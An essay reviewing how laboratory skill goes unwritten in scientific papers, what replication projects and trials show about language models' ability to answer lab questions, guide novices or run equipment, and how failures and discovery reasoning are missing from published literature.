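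A model could learn the effect of stirring from four sets of data with different outcomes if every laboratory recorded how hard it stirred, so Penn State's conclusion that a computer could not learn from such data seems too strong. If no laboratory recorded this, the model would have to treat the different outcomes as noise, or might attribute them to something else that varied between the sites. An unwritten detail can therefore make the written data misleading as well as incomplete.

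### How much the cancer papers left out

In each of these cases, someone looked for the cause of a disagreement and found it, so they are weak evidence of how often papers omit something important. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides numbers from its attempt, between 2013 and 2020, to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports how far the project got.

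| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Chosen for repetition | 193 |
| Team could write a full protocol without questions to the original authors | 0 |
| Protocol passed peer review | 87 |
| Laboratory work started | 76 |
| Protocol worked without changes | 25 |
| Completed, with or without changes | 50 |

For 17 experiments, the team needed only a few missing details, such as catalogue numbers and how densely to grow the cells. For 10, it lacked much more, sometimes including how many cells to inject into each mouse and on which days to take measurements. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they gave no help or did not reply. One group answered a request for specifics by saying that it had used a standard procedure.

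The zero in the table looks worse than it is, because the team wanted to follow the original procedure faithfully, which is stricter than getting the same result by any reasonable method. The zero is also mostly evidence about explicit knowledge that the papers left out. Most of the missing items were short facts that the authors could supply when asked. Journals were partly to blame, and one group had left out a useful assay because its journal limited the number of supplementary figures. When the team could not get a detail, the replicating laboratory sometimes filled the gap from its own standard practice, and a well-read model might be able to do the same.

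The next stage is more relevant to skill. By then the team had a complete, peer-reviewed protocol and often the original materials, yet 51 of the 76 experiments it started needed changes, and the team could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51. In one experiment, the researchers injected mice with tumour cells engineered to glow so they could tell when to begin drug treatment. The mice became ill, but the team detected no glow. It selected the brightest cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and completed the experiment. In another, at least 80% of the cells had to carry a particular gene before the work could continue. The team tried new cells, new DNA and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80% and stopped.

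The project finished 26% of what it had planned, partly because costs rose, the paperwork for sharing one piece of DNA took more than a year, and the team dropped some workable experiments to save money for others. That figure is therefore not an estimate of how many papers describe their methods well enough.

### Lack of skill or a false result

When a laboratory follows a protocol and can't reproduce a result, the protocol may have left out a step, or the original result may be wrong. Errington and colleagues accept that either could explain their difficulties. When their project released its first five replications in 2017, the trade publication PharmTech reported that two confirmed the original findings, one did not, and two were uninterpretable because the tumours grew too quickly or too slowly. Erkki Ruoslahti, an author of the paper that failed to replicate, answered that at least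 a dozen other laboratories had replicated the finding.

That reply can be checked, at least in principle. A bare appeal to skill is harder to check and can be used to defend any result. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and colleagues reported that listening to Mozart briefly improves people's scores on reasoning tests. Many other researchers tested for the effect and found no significant benefit. Rauscher replied that they were not good enough at running the experiments, as Zimmer (2026) recounts in the *New York Times*. After years of further work, other scientists concluded that there was little evidence for the effect. Yet the physicists who failed to build TEA lasers really did lack a skill, and early on the two disputes would have looked much the same to an outsider. In both, one group reported success, others reported failure, and the first group blamed the others' technique.

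Competence is easier to judge when an experiment has a sign of success that does not depend on the disputed result. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could seriously dispute that it worked. Collins told Physics Today that he had no such sign when he turned to the early gravitational-wave detectors. To know whether a detector worked, physicists needed to know whether it ought to be detecting waves, which was the question in dispute. A positive control, which tests for an effect that everyone accepts, can often partly solve this problem. A psychologist who found no Mozart effect could check whether the same tests registered the benefit of practice. If they did, a charge of incompetence would be much less plausible.

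Critics should also have to say what skill or materials an experiment needs before they know the result. The cancer project asked reviewers to approve its methods in advance, and in one case they raised no concern about using different cell lines from the same type of cancer. When the result disagreed with the original, reviewers suggested that the cell lines were responsible. They may have been right, but Errington and colleagues treated this as a new hypothesis that needed its own experiment, not as a reason to label the result inconclusive.

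Someone with a real skill should be able to teach it, by demonstration if not in words. The learner should then succeed without the teacher, as a Glasgow physicist did with sapphire at Stanford. Where expectations could influence a result, the skilled experimenter can work blind. Rauscher could have run the sessions and had the tests marked by someone who did not know which participants had heard Mozart. If an effect appears only when the marker knows, skill did not produce it. The best test is to identify the supposed skill and vary it deliberately, as a laboratory can now do with shaking and stirring.

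Counting failures can mislead. Suppose an effect is real and each new laboratory has an independent 50% chance of having the skill to find it. The chance that ten laboratories all fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the effect is not real. But if all ten worked from the same article, and it left out a crucial detail, the failures are not independent and together are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The would-be laser builders were in roughly this situation, because the same circuit diagram led them to the same mistake. Ten failures by people who had trained with the original group would be much stronger evidence. A person or model judging a disputed result from the literature would therefore need to know which researchers had visited each other's laboratories.

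Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Replication after Collins*, studied psychologists who run replications and found that the work still forces them to think about what should count as the same experiment, and what part skill, judgement and feeling play in it. Some of that thinking ends up in writing. The cancer project published protocols for 87 experiments, including many it never completed, so even the unfinished experiments added to the written record of methods.

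### Recording the skill

Arguments of this kind led some scientists to look for better ways of passing on technique, including two biologists Zimmer describes. Moshe Pritsker founded JoVE, a journal that publishes videos of complex experiments, in 2006. Lenny Teytelman started Protocols.io, a website where scientists share and discuss their procedures, in 2014. Laboratories use it to train new members after experienced ones have left. Both the journal and the website depend on someone deciding what to film or write down.

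Transfyr, a start-up that announced itself in August 2026 with $25 million in funding, tries to avoid relying on scientists to choose what to record. In its laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, most of the scientists wear small cameras on headbands and describe what they are doing into microphones. Three more cameras film each bench from above. The company also collects data from the instruments and tracks supplies down to the lot numbers on boxes of gloves, in case fumes from the gloves affect an experiment. AI models identify the objects and actions in the video and write a description every few seconds, such as that the operator pipetted a sample up and down ten times. The record is therefore partly text, and it includes details few scientists would think to write down.

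The system has already detected at least one habit that a technician did not know she had. Charlie Low, a technician from the Broad Institute with a reputation for getting experiments to work, was extracting RNA from cells using a protocol that called for a 90-second reaction. She started her timer after the reaction had begun instead of before, and let it run for 120 seconds. The extra time improved the extraction. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge. No interview with Low could have revealed it, because she believed she was following the protocol.

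This is a single example from a company with a product to sell. Most of what the cameras record will not matter, but if Transfyr tracked 1,000 irrelevant details and tested each against success at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would appear to matter by chance. Someone has to vary the details on purpose to find out which ones do matter, for instance by running the reaction for 90 seconds and for 120 with everything else the same.

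Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who worked on the cancer project, likes the idea of recording everything first and working out later what matters. But he told Zimmer that Transfyr would need detailed results to prove that it makes science better. He suggested tracking half of the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with that of the untracked half. Scientists who learned something from the tracked experiments would probably use it in the others, which would make the system look less useful than it is. Tracking every experiment in some laboratories and none in others would avoid this, but would require more laboratories because they differ so much.

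Collins is fairly optimistic about Transfyr because it works on molecular biology, where scientists have settled many of the fundamental questions. He doubts it would reveal much in fields where scientists agree on far less, including which experiments are likely to show anything important. A newcomer to such a field could watch recordings of every movement in a laboratory and still not know which experiment to do next.

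## How language models perform at laboratory work

Language models learn what laboratory skill they have mostly from text. A model might use that skill to answer questions about procedures, guide a person doing the work, or run the equipment itself. Each ability needs to be tested separately, because doing well at one is a poor predictor of doing well at the others.

### Answering questions about procedures

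The Virology Capabilities Test consists of specialised questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Virologists answering within their own specialties got 22.1% right, and the leading model in the original study got 43.8%, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, used a variant with some safeguards disabled and excluded questions the model refused, so ordinary users would get less help than this score suggests. The newest model did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge.

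Scientists learn a good deal of troubleshooting at the bench, so these scores are evidence that text carries some of this knowledge. Scores drop, however, as the tasks more closely resemble daily work. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tasks, requires open answers and often makes the model find the relevant file or paper itself. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original version, depending on the model.

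A test from Benchling, whose software biologists use to record experiments, comes closer still to bench practice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compares published protocols with the versions scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turns the differences into 149 tasks. In each task, a model receives the published protocol, a scientist's question and internet access. Another model grades its answer against a list of points drawn from the scientist's changes. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

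The models did comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse on tasks that called for tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best. In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Singhal gives examples of sensible-looking answers in which models treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, or overlooked a small change in physical technique that could ruin the experiment. Singhal co-founded Benchling, which offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI, but the examples fit the pattern in the scores.

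The 59.2% score is hard to interpret because no human experts attempted the tasks and the team chose difficult ones. One scientist's changes set the standard for each task, but another scientist might have solved the problem differently. The models also have more of the relevant knowledge than a single answer shows. Claude Opus 5's score would rise to about 75% if someone could always pick the best of ten answers, though picking it takes some expertise.

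### What a written test can show

A correct answer shows that a model has some knowledge that the question-setter could put into words. But whoever wrote the question had already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details mattered and described them, so the model did not have to. The two laboratories that got different results from breast tissue were stuck at this stage, because neither thought to mention how it mixed the cells. A test question that mentioned the mixing would have revealed much of the answer.

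The experts' low scores are another reason for caution. Virologists who get about a fifth of the questions right still run experiments that work, with the help of colleagues, reference books and second attempts. The test must therefore miss much of what makes them competent.

Some newer tests require the model to notice more for itself. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026, partly because tests built on images from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. OpenAI worked with Ligo, an enzyme-design company, to draw 100 tasks from real experiments, using gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings (DeepTech, *AI科学家的最后一关*, 2026). In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents a laboratory's own records and asked them to choose the next step. The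 best agents met only about 41% of the criteria.

Even a perfect test of this kind would leave out the physical work. A model could identify a contaminated plate from a photograph but be unable to explain to a beginner how to avoid contaminating the next one.

### Guiding a novice at the bench

The best evidence on that kind of help comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with all language models blocked. Everyone had received four hours of training in using language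 models beforehand.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no protocols or technical help, and they had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The three core tasks, out of five, were keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a low-risk virus that carries a gene into cells. Together they represent making a virus in a laboratory, so the main outcome was how many people completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the completion rate for each task.

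| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

For the main outcome, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by more than two and a half. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but there were only nine successes in total, which left roughly a one in three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds.

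Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models raise a novice's success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). The group with models got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because the same people took many of the steps and someone who fell behind early was behind at every later one. The best sign of real help comes from cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, though the difference in final success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

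A modest benefit is the most likely reading, and the trial makes a very large one improbable for novices using mid-2025 models.

### Why good answers did not become good results

Most experts had expected the models to help participants more. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, which had already outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to the evaluation group METR (2026). One of METR's researchers helped run the trial.

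Novices can get good answers from models in some settings. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on written questions and coding tasks, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, higher than the expert baseline. But experts had written the test's questions, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and then judge whether the reply made sense.

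Neither how much people used the models nor how many pictures they uploaded predicted success at cell culture, though 40% of the group never uploaded a picture. This is evidence against inexperience with models being the main problem, but Hong and colleagues suggest that people may need more skill at prompting than they could pick up in a four-hour course.

Some of the help that the models didn't provide may have required a demonstration. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. The comparison group had videos, textbooks and discussion forums, so the trial measured what a model adds to the internet, which is less than it would add for people with no other resources. Even a model with detailed information about cell culture could add little if a good video already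 covered the same points.

Plain errors by the models explain another part of the gap. The first step in DNA assembly is to choose which of the supplied pieces to join and by what method, which a person can do entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the conversations and laboratory notebooks that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

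The 41% may be inflated, since people who planned correctly were probably more careful at the bench too, and 17 people with a workable plan still failed. But the reanalysis shows that a low success rate in a laboratory does not necessarily reflect a lack of hand skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial would probably show a larger benefit, although better planning would not make the bench work easier.

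The trial does not cover people who are experienced in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the replies. But AI still seems to help professionals less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

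### Is the barrier overrated?

People in biosecurity have long treated tacit knowledge as a safeguard because they expect someone with harmful intentions but no experience to fail at laboratory work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that past weapons programmes often achieved less than their money and materials would suggest because specialised know-how was hard to transfer and depended on how the work was organised.

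SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) think this comfort is largely misplaced. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published that October, they object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it, weeks to months to learn to run a whole protocol or recognise common faults, months to years to learn to adapt a protocol, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest routes to harm do not require it.

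Jia and colleagues argue that the basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. These figures are good evidence that the skills do not take unusual talent, but weaker evidence that people can learn them alone, because students normally have teachers and a working laboratory.

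Active Site's trial tests that more directly, and its results give each side some support. In the internet group, which had no teacher and no language model, 55% of participants met the standard for cell culture. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the task to require skills normally learned from a mentor. Yet only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks. People who think the barrier is real can cite that figure, and SecureBio can reply that participants had only 156 hours and that many had received wrong advice.

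The main disagreement is over how much skill a harmful project would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases include large programmes with ambitious aims, while Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding project, so both could be right. Outsiders can hardly check SecureBio's premise, because the evidence for it would be dangerous to publish. But the argument's claim about learning holds without that premise. Basic laboratory skill is tacit in the sense that people learn it by practice, and many can learn enough of it in a few weeks.

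### Running the equipment

A robot reduces the need for hand skill. Its programmers have to enter a stirring speed as a number, so the detail that separated the four rhodium laboratories would be recorded from the start. People still need skill to set up and repair the robot.

Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes this division of labour at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Robots there mix powders, bake them, scan the products with X-rays and measure how well battery materials conduct ions. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. The lab runs all night and does experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, work stops and a graduate student is alerted, who can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the fault. Most of these faults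 would be easy for a person in the room to fix. Early on, staff also had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

The laboratory's staff also set the direction of research and decide what to test. The A-Lab's best-known mistake was in interpreting what its robots had made. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the system had made dozens of new materials within days, but outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) dates the resulting correction to January 2026 and uses the A-Lab only as evidence that such a system can work as a whole, not for its count of new materials. The robots had carried out the syntheses quickly enough, but an experienced crystallographer might have questioned the interpretation of the products on sight.

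*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study in which language-model agents designed experiments for an atomic-force microscope, operated it and analysed the results. This kind of microscope maps a surface by moving a fine probe over it. Models that answered questions about the field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

General-purpose robot arms are at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model can carry out several fixed protocols in simulation, but a real laboratory adds drifting hardware, variable reagents, contamination and unexpected faults.

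### Improving methods and designing proteins

Models have succeeded more clearly when people or existing machines do the physical work and each trial produces a number. OpenAI had GPT-5 propose changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, and after several rounds of testing the method was 79 times as efficient. OpenAI chose this method partly because it has few, well-controlled components and a clear measure of success. The Q of a sapphire crystal is a similar measure. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a project with less human labour, in which an OpenAI model designed biology experiments, a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and the model used the results to plan more.

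In protein design, a model can do even more of the work before anyone enters a laboratory. Suppose a model designs proteins to bind to a particular target, and 11% of them bind to it in laboratory tests.

That success rate would be poor for a technician following a protocol, but it can be quite enough for a designer whose proposals are cheap to test. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is

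1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 90%.

Real designs for the same target are not independent and may all fail for the same reason, so a difficult target could need many more attempts. A useful drug or enzyme must also have properties other than binding.

Tests of those other properties tend to be slower and harder to interpret. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal. A record of other people's failures is much more valuable in biomedicine than in mathematics, because biomedicine lacks quick checks.

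## Failed attempts and reconstructed reasoning in published science

Papers tend to omit most of the failed attempts and how the researchers came to try the one that worked. A paper can include either without the other. A list of failed syntheses would help a chemist avoid them without explaining why anyone tried them, and an honest account of how a chemist found a good synthesis might contain no failures.

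### The order of thought

In a 1963 BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar made the best-known complaint about missing reasoning. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they get the facts wrong.

In a typical biology paper, the authors list their results without comment and interpret them only afterwards, in the discussion. This suggests that scientists collect facts with an open mind and wait for a general truth to emerge, which is the theory of induction that Medawar attributed to John Stuart Mill. Medawar objected that nobody observes without expectations, that having an idea is a different act from testing it, and that no set of observations can guarantee a generalisation that goes beyond them. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that scientists guess a hypothesis, deduce what would follow if it were true, and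 check whether it does. He wanted scientists to put the discussion first in their papers and admit that they had guessed.

Many papers now begin with a hypothesis, but authors sometimes find a pattern in their data first and then write the introduction as if they had predicted it. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr named this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A model trained on such papers would learn from many after-the-fact explanations presented as successful predictions.

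The usual reply to Medawar is that a paper exists to justify a result, not to narrate how someone reached it. Philosophers have long separated the context of discovery from the context of justification, terms Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1938. A reader who wants to know whether a drug works needs the trial data, and an account of the researcher's false starts would get in the way. The reason is also social, according to a 1988 review in The New York Review of Books, because scientists write papers to win professional recognition and so follow the conventions their colleagues expect. The review's example is Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which says almost nothing about how he reached his theory in more than twenty years of work.

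This reply is a good defence of the scientific paper, but it accepts Medawar's description. The omitted reasoning is missing from a model's training text whether authors had good or bad grounds for leaving it out. The reply does identify something papers can teach well, which is how to argue for a result once one has it.

Some reasoning also happens during writing. In a passage Schneider quotes in *QOTD*, the historian Frederic Holmes concluded from the chemist Antoine Lavoisier's drafts that new ideas came from the effort to express old ones on paper. The finished text therefore contains the results of that effort, but readers can't tell which sentences changed the author's mind.

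### Krebs and the urea cycle

Holmes spent much of his career reconstructing research day by day from laboratory notebooks. According to Times Higher Education's *In search of that Eureka moment*, he hoped this would help him avoid the illusion that scientists march logically towards an inevitable result. One of his subjects was Hans Krebs, who worked out how the liver makes urea, the compound mammals use to get rid of surplus nitrogen.

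Krebs had spent four years as assistant to the biochemist Otto Warburg, and started work in Freiburg in April 1931, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024). He had learned from Warburg how to keep thin slices of tissue alive in a solution and measure their chemistry. That summer he and a student, Kurt Henseleit, began adding ammonia, various amino acids and other compounds to slices of liver, singly and in combination, and measuring how fast urea appeared. Ammonia gave more urea than the amino acids did, but for months they learned little from most of the combinations.

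In November they tried ammonia together with ornithine, an amino acid, and urea appeared much faster than they expected. Krebs then tested chemical relatives of ornithine, which did not have the effect. When he used much less ornithine, the slices still made far more urea than the nitrogen in the ornithine could account for. So ornithine was acting as a catalyst, meaning that it took part in the reaction and came out again unchanged. Biochemists already knew that an enzyme in the liver splits arginine into ornithine and urea. If the liver could also turn ornithine back into arginine, the process would go round in a circle. Citrulline, a compound that others had only recently described, supplied the step in between. Kulkarni and Simon, whose computer model of this work is described below, write the cycle as three reactions:

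- ornithine + ammonia + carbon dioxide → citrulline + water
- citrulline + ammonia → arginine + water
- arginine + water → ornithine + urea

Adding them up and cancelling whatever appears on both sides leaves

2 ammonia + carbon dioxide → urea + water.

The cycle regenerates ornithine, so a small amount is enough to produce a lot of urea. Krebs and Henseleit published the result in 1932, and it was the first cyclic metabolic pathway discovered, according to the University of Cambridge's *Hans Adolf Krebs*. A biochemist can justify the cycle in a page, but someone who read only that page would not guess that Krebs had begun without a cycle in mind and had spent months testing substances that are not part of it.

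Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon used Holmes's history to write a program called KEKADA, presented in *The processes of scientific discovery* (1988). It was meant to follow the strategy that Krebs's notebooks and interviews suggested. As Kulkarni and Simon (1990) explain in *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, the program sets an expectation before each experiment, for example that urea will form at a rate of between 2 and 10 units. A person then types in the actual result. If the rate is 20, the program treats this as a surprise, sets aside its current task and investigates. It has a small set of strategies for doing so: change the apparatus to make the effect larger, leave out one ingredient at a time to see which ones matter, test related substances to see how general the effect is, break the process into stages, or look for a link with another anomaly.

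KEKADA also retraced another of Krebs's discoveries, from 1933. Kulkarni and Simon gave the program the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in kidney slices. It then tried other substances and, because more than three other amino acids also produced ammonia, generalized the result to amino acids in general.

The program is evidence that people can state much of Krebs's unwritten strategy as rules. The rules are fairly ordinary, and a corpus probably contains them already, since a science textbook might well advise students to follow up surprises and vary one thing at a time. But the published paper lacks an example of someone applying them before the answer was known.

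But Kulkarni and Simon knew the answer when they chose the rules, and some of the rules apply only to the metabolic chemistry of the period. They concluded that KEKADA, as it stood, would not make a good experimental scientist. Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May later proposed a rival model of the same discovery and thought poorly of KEKADA. Both pairs had unusually good evidence, but Krebs's notebooks record what he did each day more often than why, and more than one line of reasoning can lead to the same experiments. If specialists can't agree on his reasoning from the notebooks, a model is unlikely to recover it from the paper. It might not need to in order to make discoveries, since any reasoning that leads to good experiments would do.

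Notebooks can also contradict the published account. According to *Alexander Fleming* in the London Review of Books, the historian Michael Bliss found that the results Frederick Banting and Charles Best published on insulin do not match the raw data in their notebooks. Their diabetic dogs probably survived because Banting had failed to remove the whole pancreas. If so, a model trained on the paper would learn the correct conclusion that insulin treats diabetes, but would wrongly attribute the dogs' survival to it.

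### What scientists say in meetings

Historians depend on what scientists happened to write down. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar avoided this limitation by recording scientists while they worked. *How scientists think* describes the year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States, where he taped weekly laboratory meetings and interviewed the scientists before and after. He found that many of the new ideas came up in these meetings.

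In 16 meetings the scientists used 99 analogies. Forty compared things within the same organism, and 57 compared one organism with another, as when someone guesses what a gene does in a malaria parasite from what a similar gene does in a clam. Only two came from outside biology, although creativity researchers had tended to emphasise distant analogies, such as comparing the atom to the solar system. The scientists used those two to explain something to colleagues, not to form a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues, however, cite earlier work by Dunbar for the idea that remote concepts are the main source of revised hypotheses.

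Scientists rarely remembered the analogies when Dunbar interviewed them after the meeting. In one meeting that he taped, a group worked out that an autoimmune disease must have two separate mechanisms, not the one everyone had assumed. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the researcher who had presented the data how the discovery came about. The researcher never recalled the analogies, or that several colleagues had each supplied part of the reasoning. Dunbar also found that many of the important steps were never recorded in the laboratory notebooks. He was still following the groups' publications when he wrote, so he had no count of how many analogies appeared in the papers, but scientists can hardly report analogies they have forgotten.

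Dunbar's figures are also partly encouraging for text-trained models, because much of the information behind the lost reasoning was in print. At most 28 of the 99 analogies drew on specific earlier experiments in the same laboratory. Most of the rest relied on general knowledge of biology or on public gene databases, which the scientists searched for similar sequences.

Unexpected results were common. Across four meetings in one laboratory, Dunbar counted 22 results that the scientists had expected, 18 that they had not, and 30 from exploratory experiments where they had made no prediction. The exploratory results count against Medawar's view that all experimental work starts with some expectation about the outcome.

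Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 meetings in three laboratories and found that 223 of 417 results (53%) went against the scientists' predictions. They then looked at how the scientists explained these results, both at first and when a follow-up experiment produced the same unexpected result.

| | First occurrence | After the surprise recurred |
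|---|---|---|
| Unexpected results | 223 | 84 |
| Scientists blamed the method | 196 (88%) | 33 (39%) |
| Scientists offered a theoretical explanation | 27 (12%) | 51 (61%) |

Experienced biologists also dismissed most anomalies at first, which matters for the complaint that language models ignore them. The biologists had good reason to, because experiments often go wrong through mundane faults such as a bad incubation temperature. Their skill lay in following up 154 of the 223 anomalies and changing their minds when the result recurred. Papers mostly include the surprises that survived this process. A model that learned only from papers might therefore overestimate how often a surprise is meaningful, and would see few examples of someone deciding that one wasn't.

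Scientists also make many decisions that have little to do with theory. Baker and Dunbar analysed how an immunology laboratory designed one experiment in a meeting, and found that designing it took many steps and choices even when the theory was fully specified. A methods section describes the final design, often without all the practical details, and seldom mentions the designs the scientists rejected.

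### How many failures go unpublished

Some psychology journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

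A simple calculation shows how odd the 96% is. Suppose a share π of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, a study detects a true effect with probability w (its statistical power), and it wrongly finds an effect with probability α when there is none. If researchers reported everything, the share of positive results would be

πw + (1 − π)α.

With the conventional values of w = 80% and α = 5%, the share could not exceed 80% even if every hypothesis were true. A share of 44% would mean about half the hypotheses were true, which seems plausible.

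If researchers writing ordinary papers also had a true success rate of 44%, every 96 positive results would come with about 122 negative ones, only 4 of which appear in print. The real loss is probably smaller. Some researchers try several analyses until one gives a positive result, so the study is published in a misleading form rather than lost. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas, and many of the registered reports in the sample were replications of earlier work.

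Psychology is among the more extreme fields, but the pattern is widespread. Daniele Fanelli examined more than 4,600 papers from across the sciences in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012) and found that the share reporting support for their hypothesis rose from about 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

*Publication bias in the social sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments that had all gone through one American programme, so it could include the unpublished ones. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, and 60 points more likely to be written up at all. Most of the missing studies were missing because researchers never wrote them up, rather than because journals rejected them, so opening journals' files of rejected papers would not recover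 them.

All these figures cover completed studies of a stated hypothesis. They leave out the combinations Krebs tried before ornithine and the results that Dunbar's biologists blamed on a bad incubation. No registry lists such attempts, which must far outnumber unpublished studies.

### Failures as training data

If failures are informative, models should improve when researchers include them in training data. Chemistry is a good field for testing this, because a reaction usually has a clear outcome and chemists keep notebooks.

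Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on several thousand reactions from old notebooks at Haverford College to predict whether a given mixture would form crystals. In a test using organic ingredients new to this type of synthesis, the model's conditions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those chosen by experienced chemists. The team also turned the model's predictions into a decision tree that chemists could read, which made explicit the knowledge scattered through failed experiments and suggested new hypotheses about when crystals form.

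The comparison does not show how much of the 11-point gap came from the failures. A program that predicts whether a mixture will work needs examples of both outcomes, so no version was trained on successes alone. Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) examined the question more directly in *Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity*. They studied how biases in what chemists try and report affect a model's predictions, and concluded that negative examples were of the utmost importance.

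A model trained on published reactions may also learn what chemists prefer rather than what works. Some of the same Haverford researchers investigated this in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data* (Xiwen Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019). In one family of crystals, 17% of the amines (a class of nitrogen compounds) accounted for 79% of the published structures. The researchers ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions, and found that a choice's popularity had no bearing on whether it succeeded. Models trained on a small set of these random experiments outperformed models trained on a larger set of experiments that people had chosen.

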